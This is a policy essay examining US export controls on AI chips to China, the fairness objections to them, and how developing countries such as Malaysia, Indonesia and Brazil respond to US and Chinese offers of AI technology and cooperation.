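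Some defenders of the controls worry less about particular weapons than about who builds very powerful AI first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made this case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and probably to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that both China and the United States would have such systems if China could obtain that many chips, and that otherwise the United States and its allies would have them alone, at least for a while. Because AI can help to build better AI, he thought this temporary lead might become permanent. He added that he did not want to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI, only military dominance.

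A few months later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he connected the lead to safety, arguing that democracies could "spend" part of a one- or two-year lead on learning how AI models work internally before building the most powerful ones. He returned to this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he also opposed selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party.

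This argument doesn't depend on tracing a chip to a military laboratory, so China's complaints about civilian customers do little to weaken it. The main objection is that the argument gives a few states a privilege that no one granted them. The nuclear treaty also gives five states a special status, but the other parties agreed to it and got promises in return, including one to pursue disarmament. Nobody has negotiated a similar bargain for AI. Amodei could reply that states don't normally ask a rival's permission to stay ahead of it, and that a treaty might come too late. But that would defend the lead as ordinary power politics, without giving the countries left behind a reason to accept it as fair.

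A lead also gives more time for safety work only if the leader slows down, and the export rules do not require American companies to do so. The controls may make AI somewhat less safe if the World Internet Conference's report is right that they discourage cooperation. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. Its argument still deserves consideration, but this interest is a reason to want more than the company's word that anyone would use the lead to improve safety.

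### What the licensed sales reveal

US policy since 2025 is hard to reconcile with a purely military rationale. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall below the earlier limits for China. By July it was promising to grant those licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% going to the government. By the US government's measure of processing performance, an H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as an H20.

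The payments raised legal questions, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States without staying there, and BIS required a laboratory in the United States to test each H200 shipment before it went to China.

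The January rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Under BIS's conditions, the chips must go to non-military users, the buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. Exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

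Most of these conditions make sense as security policy. Officials may see selling older chips to screened companies as a tolerable risk, but not selling the newest ones. But if screening works for the H200, it is harder to argue that every sale to a Chinese company is a potential transfer to the military. The revenue share does nothing for security, because a chip is just as useful to an army after Nvidia has paid the US Treasury. Liza Tobin, a former China specialist on the US National Security Council, asked in August 2025 whether Washington would next let Lockheed Martin sell F-35 fighters to China for a commission.

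Washington has also traded away a control it had justified on security grounds. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and Kessler spoke of closing loopholes that undermined national security. Six weeks later the bureau suspended the rule for a year under a trade deal with China, as Husch Blackwell explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, wrote in *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* that the rule might continue to serve as a "negotiating instrument".

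China bargained the same way. It suspended its October 2025 controls after the same talks, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months while negotiations continued (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026; AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve the dispute over AI chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

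Some Western executives had already doubted the security rationale. In September 2024 Christophe Fouquet, head of the Dutch chipmaking-equipment company ASML, said that US-led restrictions were becoming "economically motivated". He had a commercial interest in saying so, because ASML loses sales to the controls, but the revenue shares have since made his point look stronger. The record suggests that the security concern is real but that Washington will accept some of the risk for money or a trade deal. This partly supports China's charge that the US overstretches national security, although it doesn't show that security was a pretext from the start.

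China's own conduct also complicates its grievance. When Nvidia's H20 chip became available again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Beijing is free to choose its suppliers, but it evidently wanted independence from American chips as well as access to them.

### How far the controls bind

The controls do seem to limit Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026), Liu describes companies turning to data centres in Southeast Asia because they could not get Nvidia's best chips at home. They would have had little reason to do that if Chinese chips were good enough and plentiful. However, Quartz (2026) reported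 that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries may have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without the required licences.

China's main shortage is of chips, though it has plenty of electricity. The Institute for Progress estimates that China's output of AI chips in 2025 was at most 4% of US production. DeepSeek has nevertheless adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Every Huawei chip that runs models for users can free an American one for training, though DeepSeek's work doesn't establish that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training the largest models.

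Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop faster while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50%. He had an obvious interest in selling more chips, and China's push for domestic chips began before the controls. Beijing set production targets in 2015, seven years before the first chip controls. But the controls probably did give Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei chips that they would otherwise have avoided.

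So the controls can reduce China's computing power now and still speed up its move to self-sufficiency. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the controls. If Amodei is right that the next few years are decisive, a delay may be worthwhile even if Huawei eventually catches up. But helping Huawei build a large home market is a poor way to keep advanced computing from China's military for decades.

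## Whether developing countries share the complaint

Unlike most developing countries, China has the electricity, money and engineers for AI and lacks mainly the chips. Yet it counts itself among the Global South and presents its case as one that all these countries share. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for helping them build AI capacity to prevent "new historical injustice in AI".

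### Whom the controls restrict besides China

The presumption of denial that China faces also applies to other countries under US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran, Sudan, Somalia and Haiti. In October 2023 the United States also began to require licences for advanced chips going to much of the Middle East and Central Asia, although US officials review those applications with a presumption of approval. Sales to a buyer in Kenya or Nigeria generally needed no licence unless the buyer's parent company was Chinese.

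The AI Diffusion Rule would have changed that by sorting countries into three tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
| Second | Nearly everyone else, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, but also Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Licences, with a cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 |
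| Third | China, Macau, Russia and others under US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The cap came to about 50,000 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. A government could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. A buyer's orders did not count towards the cap if they totalled less than about 1,700 H100s a year, and companies that passed a US security review could install far more. American cloud companies could build abroad if they kept no more than 7% of their computing power in any one second-tier country.

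No African or Latin American country was in the first tier, so a developing country could fairly feel that Washington had ranked it. But the rule separated close American partners from everyone else, rather than rich countries from poor ones, and it put Switzerland in the same tier as Senegal. The cap would also have affected second-tier countries very unevenly. At roughly $25,000 per chip, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.25 billion, excluding buildings, and draw around 65 megawatts. Malaysia or India might have reached that limit within the three years, but Senegal almost certainly would not have.

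On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. One of its reasons was that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Eighteen months later, it drew up a much shorter list of countries to distrust.

### How the five listed countries responded

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the November 2026 rule names as diversion risks, had more reason than most to share China's complaint, but reported diversion in Southeast Asia complicated their case. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian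 officials who inspected its local subsidiary found server racks with the processors missing.

Singapore's government responded that it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that Singapore's ministries were also asking US officials how to "facilitate trusted access" for local companies. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, came close to endorsing the rule. She told CNBC, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment", and promised closer checks on data centres.

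Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, acknowledged "short-term uncertainty" but pointed out that exports remained possible under licence. She said "Indonesia prioritizes dialogue" and urged data centres to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026).

Brazil's government was still assessing the impact the day after the bureau filed the rule, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026) reported that the licences could affect a supercomputer the federal government wants to buy, as well as private data centres. Brazil also has a grievance the others lack, because it is far from the Southeast Asian trade at the centre of the Megaspeed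 affair. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticised the rule for never explaining why Brazil is on the list. It said the reason was probably a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data centre.

Malaysia has more at stake than most countries, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he also wanted evidence that anyone in Malaysia had re-exported chips illegally, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." By 1 December he was asking Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips, because Malaysian authorities lacked the records to enforce the controls (The News International, *Malaysia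 asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia's complaint is that it is being asked to enforce another country's rules without the means to do so.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim went furthest. He told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies making chips there export them only to the United States. (The November rule is separate and concerns chips going into Malaysia.) But The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he would not accept terms that stopped companies from China or elsewhere investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar was defending something close to the freedom to deal with willing partners, which is the most defensible part of China's case. However, he presented it as a limit in a negotiation, and said he had conceded because Malaysia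 had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

None of the five governments' reported statements invoked an equal right to develop AI or called the rule a blockade. The closest statement came from Indonesia four months before the rule, when a deputy minister said that the country was "nowhere" in the AI supply chain and that other countries were turning technology chokepoints into weapons (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*).

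They may still agree with China despite their silence on rights. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand voted in 2024 to keep the UN paragraph criticising export restrictions, but a UN vote carries little risk, whereas they could lose access to chips in a quarrel with Washington. In late November 2026 Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to all four Southeast Asian countries on the list, although the rule only requires licences. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that on 6 December Anwar called the situation "quite worrying", said that tens of thousands of workers could be affected, and sought a common position among the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The complaint may therefore grow stronger, but up to early December 2026 these governments wanted reliable access to American chips much more than they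 wanted to establish a principle.

### Electricity, money, skills and data

Computing capacity is very unequal across countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. These shares are rough because the database covers only a fraction of the world's machines. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) cites Oxford University data showing that Africa and Latin America have "almost no AI computing hubs", and also reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own 59% of the capacity in the world's largest data centres.

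Export controls explain little of this for Africa and Latin America, since most countries there could already buy the chips. The World Bank estimates that nearly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. A data centre can get its own power supply, but investors prefer places with a dependable grid and customers who are online. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts internet use at 37% in Africa and 27% in low-income countries, against 67% worldwide.

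Money is an even bigger obstacle to developing models from scratch. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027. They also describe universities without computing resources or specialised staff, and graduates who leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Poor internet connections make it harder to collect local data, so the resulting models represent local languages and cultures badly. Their discussion of the causes of unequal AI development does not include export controls, and a Nigerian start-up would still face nearly all of these problems if the United States lifted its chip controls.

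Export controls matter more to middle-income countries that have power, capital and customers. For a data-centre developer in Johor, in southern Malaysia, getting a US licence may now be the main obstacle. US limits on chipmaking equipment also affect other countries indirectly, by holding down Chinese production. Lu and Winter-Levy wrote in July 2025 that the United States was the only country able to export advanced AI chips in large quantities. A government that Washington refuses therefore has no other large supplier. This is probably the best reason for a developing country to care about restrictions aimed at China, even if it faces none itself.

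### What China has promised and delivered

China's most useful contribution so far is software. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, during the Shanghai conference in July. Many Chinese models also cover languages that Western companies neglect. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, while Meta's Llama 4, an American open-weight model, supports 12. Lu and Winter-Levy suspect some of this is marketing.

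A country that downloads a model's weights for free still needs hardware to run it. Even if each of Kimi K3's parameters takes up only 4 bits, the model occupies 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80, so an operator needs at least 18 of them just to load the model. Smaller models can run on one chip or an ordinary computer, which makes them more realistic for a ministry or university with little money. But the largest Chinese models still require advanced chips, most of which are American.

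Xi's pledges in Shanghai are modest by comparison. China promised 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, or about eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries. It also promised to let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system that could save lives at little cost, and to develop AI centres with six regional groups. Some of that work predates the speech, because China already had a joint AI centre with the ASEAN countries, and the BRICS group of emerging economies had one too.

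China's own account of what it has delivered is a progress report on its capacity-building plan, released in October 2026. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun discussed it in People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), but gave no figures for people trained or systems installed. He said that all countries have a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development". Taken literally, this goes further than the 2023 initiative, in which China mainly objected to obstruction. Ending obstruction does not by itself give a country capabilities it lacks, so a right to them implies a right to be supplied. China has not accepted a duty to supply them, and a thousand training places a year would fulfil very little of such a duty.

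The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is the most ambitious part of China's offer. Ng and Chan report that 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement with China in July 2026. In May the Indian researcher Basu had written in *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed. The signatures have made that remark out of date, but his broader judgement still looks right, because far fewer countries joined WAICO than the 105 that voted for China's peaceful-uses text in 2024, and members don't necessarily take China's side. Indonesia decided to join but insisted that it would work with both China and the US (Indra and Tasyarani (2026), *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US*). It decided to join despite analysts' warnings that membership could limit its access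 to American models (Yuniar (2026), *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*).

### What the United States offers, and how reliably

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the proposals it selects with loans and diplomacy. Two days before the order, Lu and Winter-Levy had complained that US strategy mostly overlooked countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya in favour of wealthy Gulf states. The order nominally addressed that gap but promised nothing to any particular country.

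American companies' spending matters more at present. Anwar cited a $15 billion Google project in Malaysia, which is worth far more than eight training places a year. But companies invest where they expect a return, so countries without reliable power or paying customers get little of this investment. China's state banks are more willing to lend to those countries, and its cloud companies typically charge 20 to 40% less than American ones in Southeast Asia, according to Lu and Winter-Levy.

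In December 2025, Washington launched Pax Silica, a group of partners that cooperate on AI supply chains. India and the Philippines have joined, which suggests that these two large developing countries saw more to gain inside an American-led group than in denouncing it as exclusive. *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (Aqil, 2026) describes Southeast Asia as caught between Pax Silica and WAICO. But membership does not guarantee American trust. Singapore was among the first to sign, and eleven months later it was on the list of diversion risks. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026).

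Even paying customers can lose that access abruptly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and customers got them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Semafor, a news site, reported "massive disruptions" for companies and governments outside the United States that used the models.

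The interruption lasted less than three weeks and was not aimed at developing countries. But a hospital or tax office that relies on a hosted American model now has to consider that the US government may cut off access without warning. Open-weight models have an advantage here because nobody can switch off a copy that has already been downloaded, though Chinese companies may not keep releasing their best models this way. A Chinese model that runs only on its developer's servers would be just as vulnerable to a decision in Beijing.

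### Dependence and choice

A US State Department spokesperson told Semafor that China's offers follow a familiar pattern, in which promises of partnership "give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure". *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, published by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, explains how this can happen. Chinese companies sell networks, data centres and applications as a bundle, often with state loans. A government that buys one part of the bundle finds it easier to buy the next from the same supplier, and harder to switch to another. DFRLab also raises concerns about surveillance technology exports and opaque loan terms.

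Basu warns that a Chinese language model might automatically suppress content on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever a customer uses it. This would matter far more to schools and newspapers than to a ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about crop disease.

Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud system and now runs a government-backed research institute, gave Semafor the Chinese reply: "Having a choice for the rest of the world is very important." Open weights do provide a choice, because users with the skills can retrain a model and remove many of its restrictions. The risk of dependence is much greater with a bundle of Chinese networks, cloud services and debt than with a downloaded model, and critics weaken their case when they treat the two alike.

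American strategists also want other countries to depend on US technology. Lu and Winter-Levy recommend spreading US cloud services partly because customers find it hard to switch, and because supplying them would give Washington "a lever to deny adversaries access". They also want recipients to align with US export controls and remove Chinese equipment from sensitive networks. A developing country can reasonably conclude that both China and the United States hope to lock it in.

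Several governments already buy from both sides and keep their own rules. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, a paper from the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have bought Chinese digital infrastructure without importing Chinese regulation. They drew instead on their own traditions and on European and UN norms. Cameroon is testing a model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the Tanzanian government's ICT Commission, told Semafor that "America leads the pack" in AI and that China is "just catching up". He is developing a national AI model that local start-ups can build with either American or Chinese technology.
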